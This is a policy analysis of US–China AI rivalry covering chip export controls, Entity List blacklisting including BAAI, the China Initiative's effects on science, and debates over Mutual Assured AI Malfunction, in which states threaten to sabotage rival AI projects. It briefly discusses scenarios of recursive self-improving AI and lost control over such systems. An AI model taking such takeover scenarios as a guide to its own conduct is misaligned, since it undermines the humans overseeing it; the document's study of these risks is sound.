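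The objection that controls push China to replace foreign chips sooner is partly a disagreement about timing. A few years of delay could be very valuable if extremely powerful AI arrives before the end of the decade, because China is unlikely to match the best foreign chips by then. If such AI arrives in the late 2030s, the controls may have stopped working and left China with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. Amodei's case for the controls and Chan's warning about their long-term effects could therefore both be right.

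A bigger problem is that a lead over China improves safety only if someone uses it for that purpose. OpenAI can't use a seven-month lead over China to slow down if Anthropic or Google would overtake it in three months. Amodei's argument therefore depends on rules that bind all American companies, which the US government has so far been reluctant to impose. BIS gives "technological superiority" as an aim of its January 2026 rule, which fits Qian's impression that Washington simply wants the largest lead it can get. Without domestic limits, controls on China may widen the lead without slowing the race among American companies.

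The events of November 2026 only partly support the claim that controls harm negotiations. Washington announced its remote-access rule days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on the day of their talks. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. But the meeting went ahead. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that, according to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Five days later, China extended its suspension of the mineral ban.

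Controls may have given Beijing a reason to negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Washington might therefore be able to offer relief from the controls in a deal like Stafford and Trager's. The H200 is a discouraging precedent, however, because Washington offered the chip without asking for limits on Chinese AI in return, and Beijing then kept most of the supply out.

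Talks about chips may also leave less time for talks about slowing AI down and other shared dangers, if Chinese officials spend their meetings trying to get controls lifted. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes AI chips as one of the main disputes left after the summit. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, the suspension of the mineral ban ends on 27 January, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain licences under the new rule. China has so far threatened to retaliate but has not done so, but most of the rule's effect on Chinese companies is still to come.

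## US restrictions on Chinese research institutions and researchers

The chip controls apply to every buyer in China. The United States also uses its Entity List to restrict exports to individual organisations, including universities and laboratories. From 2018 to 2022 it separately investigated scientists in America for their links to China. These measures come closer than the chip controls to reshaping China's research institutions. Blacklisted companies have shrunk and many scientific ties have ended, but economists disagree about whether the companies do less research, and the main studies leave out laboratories.

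### What a listing does

BIS started the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. It now lists organisations for many other national security and foreign policy reasons. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts 1,097 Chinese entries. Before 2018 the United States never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year, but since then it has added an average of 140 a year.

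Sending a listed organisation goods or technology covered by US export rules generally requires a licence. In practice the rules cover almost any American product, from laboratory instruments to ordinary servers, and some foreign goods, such as those in which controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the value. A German company would therefore need an American licence to sell a listed university a microscope with a third of its value in such parts. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for most listed Chinese organisations.

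Scientists at a listed laboratory can still read American papers, download open models and publish their own work, because US export rules do not cover published research. However, American colleagues need a licence to give them unpublished controlled technology, and a cautious university may decide that any joint project is too risky.

The list is a weak way to reform an institution. An organisation can ask BIS to remove it, but Albertson and colleagues say that removals are rare and often correct clerical errors. A laboratory that gave up military work would therefore have little reason to expect to regain access. By contrast, the Allies in occupied Germany licensed laboratories that accepted their rules and inspections.

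BIS's Unverified List comes closer to such a bargain. It names organisations whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check, including just over 100 Chinese companies. Listed organisations lose some exemptions from licensing, and BIS moves them to the Entity List if they refuse an inspection for 60 days. If an inspection goes well, BIS can take them off the Unverified List.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

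In March 2025 BIS added 80 organisations to the Entity List, more than 50 of them Chinese. One was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which describes itself as a private non-profit research institute. BAAI develops large AI models and brings Chinese AI companies together. At its June 2024 conference, the heads of four leading AI companies, including Moonshot and Zhipu, discussed the path to AGI.

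According to Value The Markets' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, a government review committee judged that BAAI had developed large AI models. The article also reported that the newly listed Chinese companies had sought American know-how for military use. According to Iran Watch's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), BIS's wider aims were to limit China's access to very powerful computers and quantum technology for military purposes and to impede its hypersonic weapons.

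Little is publicly known about how the listing affected BAAI. Like every Chinese buyer, BAAI already needed a licence for the most advanced AI chips. The listing extended this requirement to weaker chips, ordinary equipment and spare parts, so the damage depended on how much BAAI relied on American hardware that unlisted Chinese buyers could get without a licence. The US could not recall the models BAAI had already published.

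BAAI said the decision had no factual basis and asked Washington to withdraw it, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025), published in the state-owned China Daily, reported BAAI's claims that its research was open to the public and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety.

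This defence does not refute the American accusation, since a laboratory can publish its models and also work for the military. Still, The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI risks. The United States had blacklisted one of the few Chinese laboratories that already discussed those risks with foreigners.

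### What happened to blacklisted companies

The best measurements of a listing's effects are for companies. Albertson and colleagues estimate that a listing cut revenue by 58%, jobs by 33% and total assets by 36%, on average, over the next five years. The loss of revenue grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, though the five-year figure covers only companies that Washington listed before 2020.

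Albertson and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why restricting what a company can buy hurts its sales so badly: its products may get worse without American parts, it may be unable to fill orders, or customers may treat the listing as a warning.

They found no clear effect on solvency, which suggests that most listed companies survive. But they studied only companies that kept reporting their finances for at least three years after the listing, which would exclude any that closed soon after being listed.

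Studies disagree on whether these companies also do less research. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, found that blacklisted companies applied for fewer patents, and that the fall was larger after adjusting for patent quality, measured by citations from later patents. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found a large increase in patents. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no clear change in research spending.

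| Study | Blacklisted companies | Years | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149, both publicly traded and private | 2012–2024 | Companies in the same industries, weighted to resemble them | Revenue −58%, jobs −33%, assets −36% |
| Cao and colleagues | Patenting companies blacklisted in 2013–2019 | 2006–2021 | Companies in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
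| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and technology companies blacklisted in 2018–2022 | 2015–2022 | Companies with similar productivity, ownership and subsidies | No clear change in research spending; assets −6%, subsidies +23% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 publicly traded companies | 2017–2022 | Other publicly traded companies, unmatched | Patents +66% |

The gap between the two patent studies is even wider than it appears in the table. Zhang and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.66 on a logarithmic scale and read it as a 66% increase. Cao and colleagues convert their own logarithmic result into a true percentage, and the same conversion would turn 0.66 into an increase of about 94%.

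### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that the studies compare blacklisted companies with different groups. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the blacklisted companies were larger and younger than the comparison companies before Washington listed them, and filed roughly three times as many patents, so they might have pulled further ahead anyway. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for size, age and several other differences and found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the listings, but with a sample of 30 companies they could easily have missed a modest difference. Cao and colleagues compared companies with similar patent histories, which makes their result more convincing.

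The decline in patents came entirely from companies that had previously shared patents with inventors in the United States. Companies without such partners did not file fewer patents, and on some measures filed more. A sample with few American partnerships could therefore show no decline, or even an increase.

Patents are an imperfect measure of research. A company that has lost its American suppliers may patent many minor substitutes, which raises its patent count without bringing it closer to the leading technology. Losing foreign customers may also lead a company to stop filing patents abroad even if its research continues, and Cao and colleagues found that international applications fell.

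Measuring research by spending also has problems. Some earlier studies found that blacklisted companies spent a larger share of their assets on research, and concluded that they did more of it. But this share can rise simply because assets fall. A company with assets of 100 million yuan and a research budget of 10 million spends 10% of its assets on research. If its assets fall by 6% and its budget stays the same, the share rises to 10.6% without any extra research. Hayakawa and Yang think this may explain the earlier findings.

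State subsidies may also hide part of the damage. The 23% increase that Hayakawa and Yang found came mainly from companies whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial. Companies under case-by-case review built up their inventories instead, probably because they expected tighter rules. Even if a company's research budget stayed stable, the listing may have harmed the company and the government may have made up for the loss.

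The studies also cover different periods after a listing. Hayakawa and Yang follow companies for only about a year, when stockpiles and subsidies can still offset some of the effects. Zhang and colleagues found that the rise in patents peaked two years after the listing and then weakened. Albertson and colleagues found that revenue kept falling for five years, which would eventually make it harder to pay for research.

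A simple before-and-after comparison of Huawei's research spending can be misleading. Hayakawa and Yang report that it rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before Washington blacklisted the company, to 161.5 billion in 2022. That is about 12% a year, down from about 19% a year between 2015 and 2018. The listing may have pushed Huawei to spend more than it could comfortably afford and still left it spending less than it otherwise would have.

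These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that a 2007 control on certain products increased Chinese research. An importer that can't buy one product knows what to develop, and it keeps its other American suppliers and partners. A blacklisted company can lose nearly all its American suppliers and partners at once. Cao and colleagues found a similar split among companies that the US had not blacklisted. Patents fell slightly at Chinese companies in the same fields as blacklisted ones, but rose slightly at companies that developed technology used in those fields.

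A listing therefore probably shrinks a company, and weakens its research if the company depended on American partners, but it does not reliably reduce its research spending. This may not hold for a laboratory like BAAI, which does not rely on sales for its funding. A laboratory depends more on its researchers and their contacts, which the United States has affected in other ways.

### The China Initiative

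The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. The initiative brought only 77 cases, few of which included espionage charges. In many of them, prosecutors accused researchers of hiding Chinese jobs or income while receiving US government grants. The department ended the programme in early 2022.

The China Initiative affected many more people than those charged under it. In a 2021 survey of scientists at leading American universities, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China said they had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration there. The most common reason was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese colleagues because of the Initiative.

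In *Scientific Isolation*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) measured how the new American restrictions, which also included investigations by the National Institutes of Health, affected researchers in China. They compared 23,662 Chinese researchers who had often written papers with Americans but never with Europeans to 17,858 who had often written with Europeans but never with Americans. The two groups had published at similar rates before 2018, so a later difference probably came from the restrictions.

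The researchers who had worked with Americans lost about 6% of their yearly citations and published about 9% fewer papers in leading journals. They replaced their American co-authors with people from elsewhere who had weaker publication records. The most productive researchers and those in fields led by the United States suffered most.

Losing an American colleague also reduced output by more than that person's share of the work. If one of a paper's four authors is American, an even split would put the loss at a quarter of a paper. Aghion and colleagues' estimates imply a loss close to a whole paper, as though the research could not have happened without the American.

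The effect on China as a whole is less certain. Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate the loss at about 4% of all Chinese papers but 20% of those in leading journals. China published about 60,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 and might otherwise have published 72,000. They call the national effect modest because the upward trend continued. They reach the 20% figure by attributing the whole decline in joint papers after 2018 to American policy, although the pandemic disrupted travel and research for part of that period.

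### Where the students went

Chinese students were already turning away from American universities before the China Initiative began. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used online CVs to follow 129,223 people who started doctorates in science and related fields between 2008 and 2019. It identified ethnically Chinese students by their names and compared them with the other students before and after 2016, when US-China relations began to worsen.

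Ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, a fall of 15% relative to the average for all students in the sample. The drop was 5.7 points among those with earlier degrees from top universities.

Most of the students who stayed away seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries, where enrolment rose by 2.2 percentage points, or 13%. Flynn and colleagues found no increase in enrolment in China. They estimate that about 5,760 fewer students from China started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 than otherwise would have. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States.

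The United States probably lost many future scientists as a result. In 2012, 83% of Chinese doctoral graduates in these fields took jobs in the country. At that rate, about 4,800 of the missing students would have stayed to work. These estimates may not hold for all students, because people who post their CVs online publish more than other researchers.

Official restrictions don't seem to explain the whole change. The decline began before the China Initiative and the tighter visa rules of 2018, and it was stronger at universities in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues think that many students stayed away because they expected hostility. If so, ending a programme such as the Initiative might not quickly restore students' trust. The study's data stop in 2019, too early to show whether students came back after the Initiative ended.

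Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States published 8–11% less and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Researchers in China who had relied on American science showed little or no decline. This seems to conflict with Aghion and colleagues' findings, but the two studies define dependence on America differently. Flynn and colleagues looked at researchers who cited American papers, which they could still read, while Aghion and colleagues looked at researchers who had American coauthors and lost some of them.

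### Secrecy about Chinese supercomputers

Pressure on institutions may also have made it harder to see what they are building. The Top500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, but it includes only machines whose owners run a standard test and submit the score. In 2022, when China had more machines in the ranking than any other country, Chinese owners stopped submitting new ones. Some had already begun to hold back by 2021, when a Chinese team won a leading supercomputing prize with a new Sunway machine that had not appeared in the ranking.

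Chinese supercomputer owners had good reason to avoid attention, since a high score in the Top500 ranking would have identified their machines to US officials. In 2021 the United States blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, including national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, according to Cao and colleagues. One aim of the March 2025 listings was to limit China's access to "exascale" computers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second.

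The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. China may have wanted to hide its best machines for military reasons whatever the United States did. Its government was already making science more inward-looking in other ways, and in March 2020 it stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals.

The Top500 gave both governments comparable figures for some of each other's largest machines, although it was never a full measure of AI capacity, because its test is designed for scientific computing and many AI companies don't enter their clusters. American analysts now have to rely more on research papers, purchasing records and intelligence. Where these sources are incomplete, analysts may assume the worst, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

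### What this does to the risk of an arms race

Slower Chinese research reduces the risk of an arms race if it leaves China less able to compete without making it more determined to try. The measured slowdown is small compared with the growth of Chinese science, and nobody has shown that it reached the leading AI laboratories. The extra subsidies also suggest that the Chinese government responds to listings by spending more on the companies the US government wants to weaken. Slower research therefore probably reduces the risk only slightly, if at all.

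The loss of scientific ties is harder to judge, because China obtained military or commercial secrets through some of them. Flynn and colleagues note that many American policies responded to forced technology transfer and corporate espionage. Preventing these can protect the American lead, but driving away students, most of whom would have stayed to work in the United States, weakens it even if they do not go to China.

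The US would also find it hard to slow Chinese research in this way without isolating it, because much of the fall in both patents and citations seems to have come from broken relationships with Americans. Those relationships also let scientists in each country learn what the other country is working on and whether it takes safety seriously.

Reduced visibility most clearly raises the risk, although it is uncertain how much of the secrecy American pressure caused. Overall, these measures have probably increased the risk slightly, because they have little effect on China's ability to race and the loss of contact and information is harder to reverse. Blacklisting is easier to justify for a laboratory that mainly designs weapons, which is unlikely to share much with foreigners anyway, than for an institute like BAAI, which publishes models and talks to foreign safety researchers. BIS could reduce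 the loss by offering such institutes a way off the Entity List in return for inspections, as it already does for companies on the Unverified List. Some would refuse, and inspectors could miss hidden military work, but the offer would at least give laboratories a reason to be open.

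## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Chip controls and blacklists weaken a rival gradually, if at all. Some American strategists have suggested a more direct check, in which each great power threatens to disable any AI project that could give its rival overwhelming power. If the threat worked, nobody would have to carry it out. It might restrain both the United States and China, but it would also give each a reason to hide its most important work.

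### The case for mutual sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and expect to survive the reply. That September Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument and answered its critics. It has four steps:

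1. A state would see a rival's monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to its survival.
2. It could recognise a project heading for such a monopoly in time to act.
3. It could disable that project.
4. Knowing this, no state would try to race ahead alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja give two reasons for the fear. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure those rivals. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. They worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. Recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one. If it let a country do ten years of research in one, a six-month lead would amount to five years of research.

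Some analysts think a state could find and disrupt a rival's AI project because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is also lax.

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to do more than make threats. They propose that states discuss which activities they would not tolerate, use mild measures before severe ones, and develop ways to verify what is happening inside data centres. The arrangement would only have to last some years, until states could replace it with something more stable.

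MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. MAD deterred an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM is supposed to stop a project before it succeeds. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that prevention doesn't need the things retaliation needs, such as weapons that survive an attack or certainty about who the attacker was. That is true, but it leaves out an advantage of retaliation. A government with well-protected missiles can wait to find out whether a warning is a false alarm, while a government that believes its rival is weeks from superintelligence may feel it has no time to check.

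### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that great powers will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's dash for superintelligence, whatever anyone recommends. It also argues that governments should encourage this situation and make it more stable. These two claims are easy to confuse, and they appear within a few sentences of each other in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece that introduced the idea to a wider public. The piece predicts that mutual sabotage will become "the default regime" and then calls on the United States to make its own threats clear.

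Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the forecast that states will sabotage a rival's AI project from the recommendation that they should, because someone could accept either one alone. A pessimist might expect sabotage and think it would lead to war. Someone who fears uncontrolled AI most might doubt that China would act but wish that it would. In Root's game, mutual sabotage is the equilibrium even though both countries would do better by cooperating, so the game gives some support to the forecast but none to the recommendation.

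The effect on arms-race risk depends on whether governments would turn to sabotage anyway. If they would, rules about when and how they do it can only help. If they would not, an American policy of threatening Chinese laboratories would create a new danger, just as a crash programme to win an AI race could start one.

Promoting MAIM would also require the United States to leave its own projects exposed. According to Delaney, a government that preferred mutual sabotage to an American dash for superintelligence would put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what American laboratories were doing. It would also try to make Beijing more worried about superintelligence. Limiting cybersecurity is hard to reconcile with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI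 away from terrorists, because a laboratory that Chinese spies can enter may be open to other intruders as well.

### Whether a monopoly is worth a war

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world. China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and it might stay close. It could probably also steal an American model. Nuclear forces might survive whatever a superintelligence could do to them, leaving the weaker side able to retaliate.

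In a reply under their article, a commenter who appears to be one of the paper's authors accepts that a small, lasting gap would give neither side much reason for sabotage. The incentive depends on whether the gap would grow suddenly during a recursion. The commenter also suggests that stealing a model is a form of sabotage under MAIM, since theft narrows the gap. On this view, a country that could reliably steal its rival's best models would have little need to attack.

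Others expect no sudden jump. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others, because new drugs have to pass trials and factories take time to build. CNAS similarly argues that a state with AGI would have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might sometimes be unworkable.

Deterrence, however, depends more on what Beijing believes than on what is true. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He expects China to become more aware of AI's implications as the technology advances, but thinks its establishment may still find such speculative predictions hard to accept. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not think a moment of great disadvantage is approaching. If so, the fear MAIM depends on is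 currently weak. Chinese leaders would have to become more frightened of American AI before the threat could work, and that fear would also give them a reason to race.

### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could follow each other's progress closely enough for deterrence to work. First, chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had needed much less hardware than American developers. Second, a breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies could confirm it. Third, the work is spread across many places, with at least a dozen American laboratories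 developing frontier models. Fourth, spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal from it, so the monitoring could itself cause a crisis.

Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was rushing towards superintelligence. They might also miss a new type of model that needed few chips.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real attempts at dominance are rare. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 large AI projects are real attempts, and that analysts recognise 90% of these but wrongly raise the alarm over 10% of the rest. They would catch 45 real attempts and raise 95 false alarms, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false even though they judged 90% of the projects correctly. The numbers are invented, but the problem would arise with any rare event.

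Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes every race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to respond. They may be right about the timing, but more time doesn't help a government that is watching the wrong things. A threat of sabotage also makes existing ignorance more dangerous, because an analyst's mistake that might otherwise lead to a larger research budget could lead to an attack.

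Arnold thinks China can see into American AI projects more easily than the United States can see into Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is so poor and Chinese companies are much harder to infiltrate. The United States can learn a lot from the models that Chinese companies publish, but a company with a truly dangerous model would probably not publish it.

### Where to draw the line

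AI research has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could advance towards superintelligence in steps so small that none of them seemed worth a war. China would then never find the right moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursion, when a huge fleet of AI systems would be developing the next generation without people. Disruption would then "clearly be warranted", they write. They also say that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be.

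But everyone knows when a power cut has hit half a country. The move to recursion would probably be gradual and happen inside a company's computers. Laboratories already use AI in their research, so an outsider would have to judge how much of the work people still did. Ambiguity about the response can deter an attack that everyone would notice, but it is much less useful if the two sides can't agree on whether the forbidden act has occurred.

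Threats of sabotage also risk escalation. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND critique published the month the paper appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called such threats "unilateral and coercive". According to Mazarr's later summary of their case, the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. And because nobody could identify the moment of danger, they expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

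Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could threaten to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. Most governments today would call an attack on a data centre an outrage and a large training run normal business, but they expect this to change, just as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 but was later accepted. Delaney notes that a state could start with cyberattacks, which are already common, rather than missiles, and leave time for talks before anything worse happened. This makes the threat of a first attack more believable, but not the threat of the most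 severe attacks, and a determined rival might put up with the milder ones.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

A government deciding whether to race would compare the likely results of racing and stopping. Let V be its gain relative to stopping if it reaches superintelligence first, and K its loss relative to stopping if its rival wrecks the project. Suppose it has a 20% chance of finishing before the rival can act. Racing is then better on average if 0.2 × V is greater than 0.8 × K, so the threat of sabotage deters the government only if K is more than a quarter of V.

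Rehman and colleagues in effect argue that K is close to zero, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. If they are right, even a slim chance of success makes racing worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is partly to raise K by imposing increasingly severe measures on a state that continues to race. They also argue that a threat can help even if it deters no one, because the racing state would have to spend research money on protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

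A threat could also work better if the threatening side offered to stop too, since a government has much less to fear from stopping if its rival does the same. This reduces V in the formula, because part of the value of finishing first is avoiding second place. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects. Sabotaging American AI while expanding Chinese AI would look like an attempt to win, and the United States would have strong reason to keep fighting.

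### Dispersed and hardened computing

Threats to sabotage an AI project assume that it has a site vulnerable to attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Better distributed training, which splits the work among many sites, could leave a project with no single important location. A government that took the threat seriously might also build its data centres underground.

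Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a frontier project would take a long time and slow the project down. This is a good argument for the next few years, but it is based on the present state of the technology, which the threat would give both countries a reason to change. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow shows that a state can start building underground long before anyone bombs its facilities.

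Supporters of MAIM know this, and the reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that states that value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing power concentrated even when they no longer need to. Each would have to trust that the other had not built a hidden reserve, so the agreement would depend on the inspections that the threat of sabotage was supposed to encourage.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Even a stable understanding between the United States and China would not remove that danger.

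### When leaders would choose to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when the prospect of AGI might lead a state to start a war. According to the newsletter Import AI, their framework has four variables:

- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
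- what it would cost
- whether leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The pressure to sabotage a rival's project is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first country will keep its lead. Governments can hold these beliefs whether or not they are true. Import AI concludes that explaining the power of advanced AI to politicians may make them more willing to attack.

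The framework also shows that supporters and critics of MAIM focus on different parts of the same decision. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly discuss the size of the shift, which makes an attack look rational, while the RAND critics mostly discuss whether an attack would work and what its downsides would be, which makes it look foolish. A leader would have to consider both. If Chinese leaders thought that war over Taiwan was coming regardless, for example, the added downsides of attacking American AI would seem much smaller.

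Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI might have better weapons and defences, and so expect to lose less by attacking. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

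That finding fits poorly with MAIM, which is mainly meant to let the country that is behind restrain the leader by threatening sabotage. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a country that falls behind should worry at least as much about the leader attacking it.

Delaney is one of the few writers to put numbers on the forecast. He imagines the United States ahead and China threatening sabotage, and counts China as having acted only if it delays American AI by at least six months. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the outcome that MAIM predicts. The same estimates imply a chance for each of the alternatives:

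| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not act | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China acts and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China acts and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Delaney estimates that sabotage would lead the United States to back down in three of every five cases. The rest would not all end in war, but they are the cases in which the two countries would come closest to it. His three estimates are informed guesses, and small changes in them matter. If each were ten points higher, the chance of the outcome MAIM predicts would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%.

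His figures don't necessarily conflict with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, because he counts cyberattacks and covert damage as well as open attacks. Countries have often sabotaged each other without going to war, as the United States and Israel apparently did to Iran with Stuxnet.

### Data centres as military targets

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The attacks made it harder to dismiss strikes on data centres as purely theoretical, but they are only loosely connected to MAIM. Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it hit commercial buildings in neighbouring countries rather than in the United States. The attacks suggest that a war between the United States and China, whatever started it, would probably put data centres at risk, but they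 are weak evidence about whether either country would bomb one in peacetime.

Five months later, CNAS published its proposal for an exercise in blocking Chinese AGI. According to press accounts, Jacob Stokes of CNAS wrote that in an extreme case the government should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system was finished. He said officials would have to decide which sites to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. The study's summary does not mention strikes.

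Press reports that mentioned strikes were therefore accurate, but running an exercise is not the same as recommending an attack. The exercise might well convince officials that an attack would fail. The Chinese government probably sees little difference, judging by the angry response in the Chinese state press.

The proposal also reverses MAIM, because the United States is ahead in AI and would be attacking a Chinese project to protect its lead. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of attack more likely. CNAS's trigger is AGI, which Hendrycks and Khoja reject as too empty a threshold to shape a rival's expectations. CNAS itself warns that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. It recommends that the U.S. government track key inputs and performance thresholds, and prepare to copy or steal Chinese AGI technology if China develops it first. Theft would be less dangerous than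 a strike and would narrow the gap without destroying anything.

### Surviving second place

RAND researchers have proposed making attacks less tempting instead of threatening them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to "ride out" the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it. Mueller also co-wrote RAND's critique of MAIM. Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when each superpower became less afraid of a surprise attack once it was confident it could survive one.

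Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other's progress closely, and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also protect power grids, computer networks and other essential systems against AI-enabled attacks from any source. Mazarr admits that the promises alone would carry little weight because the two countries trust each other so little.

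This approach could reduce the motive to race as well as the motive to attack, because a country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to take risks to come first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner had the same effect and could lead both states to pause.

RAND and the supporters of MAIM disagree most sharply over protecting data centres. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden them so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid hardening because a rival could see it as a drastic escalation. If the United States moved its best AI systems into a mountain, Frelinger and Mueller could say that China had less reason to attack, since an attack would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja could say that China would lose its last means of stopping an American monopoly, and so would have to strike before the mountain was ready or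 race harder. Who was right would depend on whether Chinese leaders feared such a monopoly.

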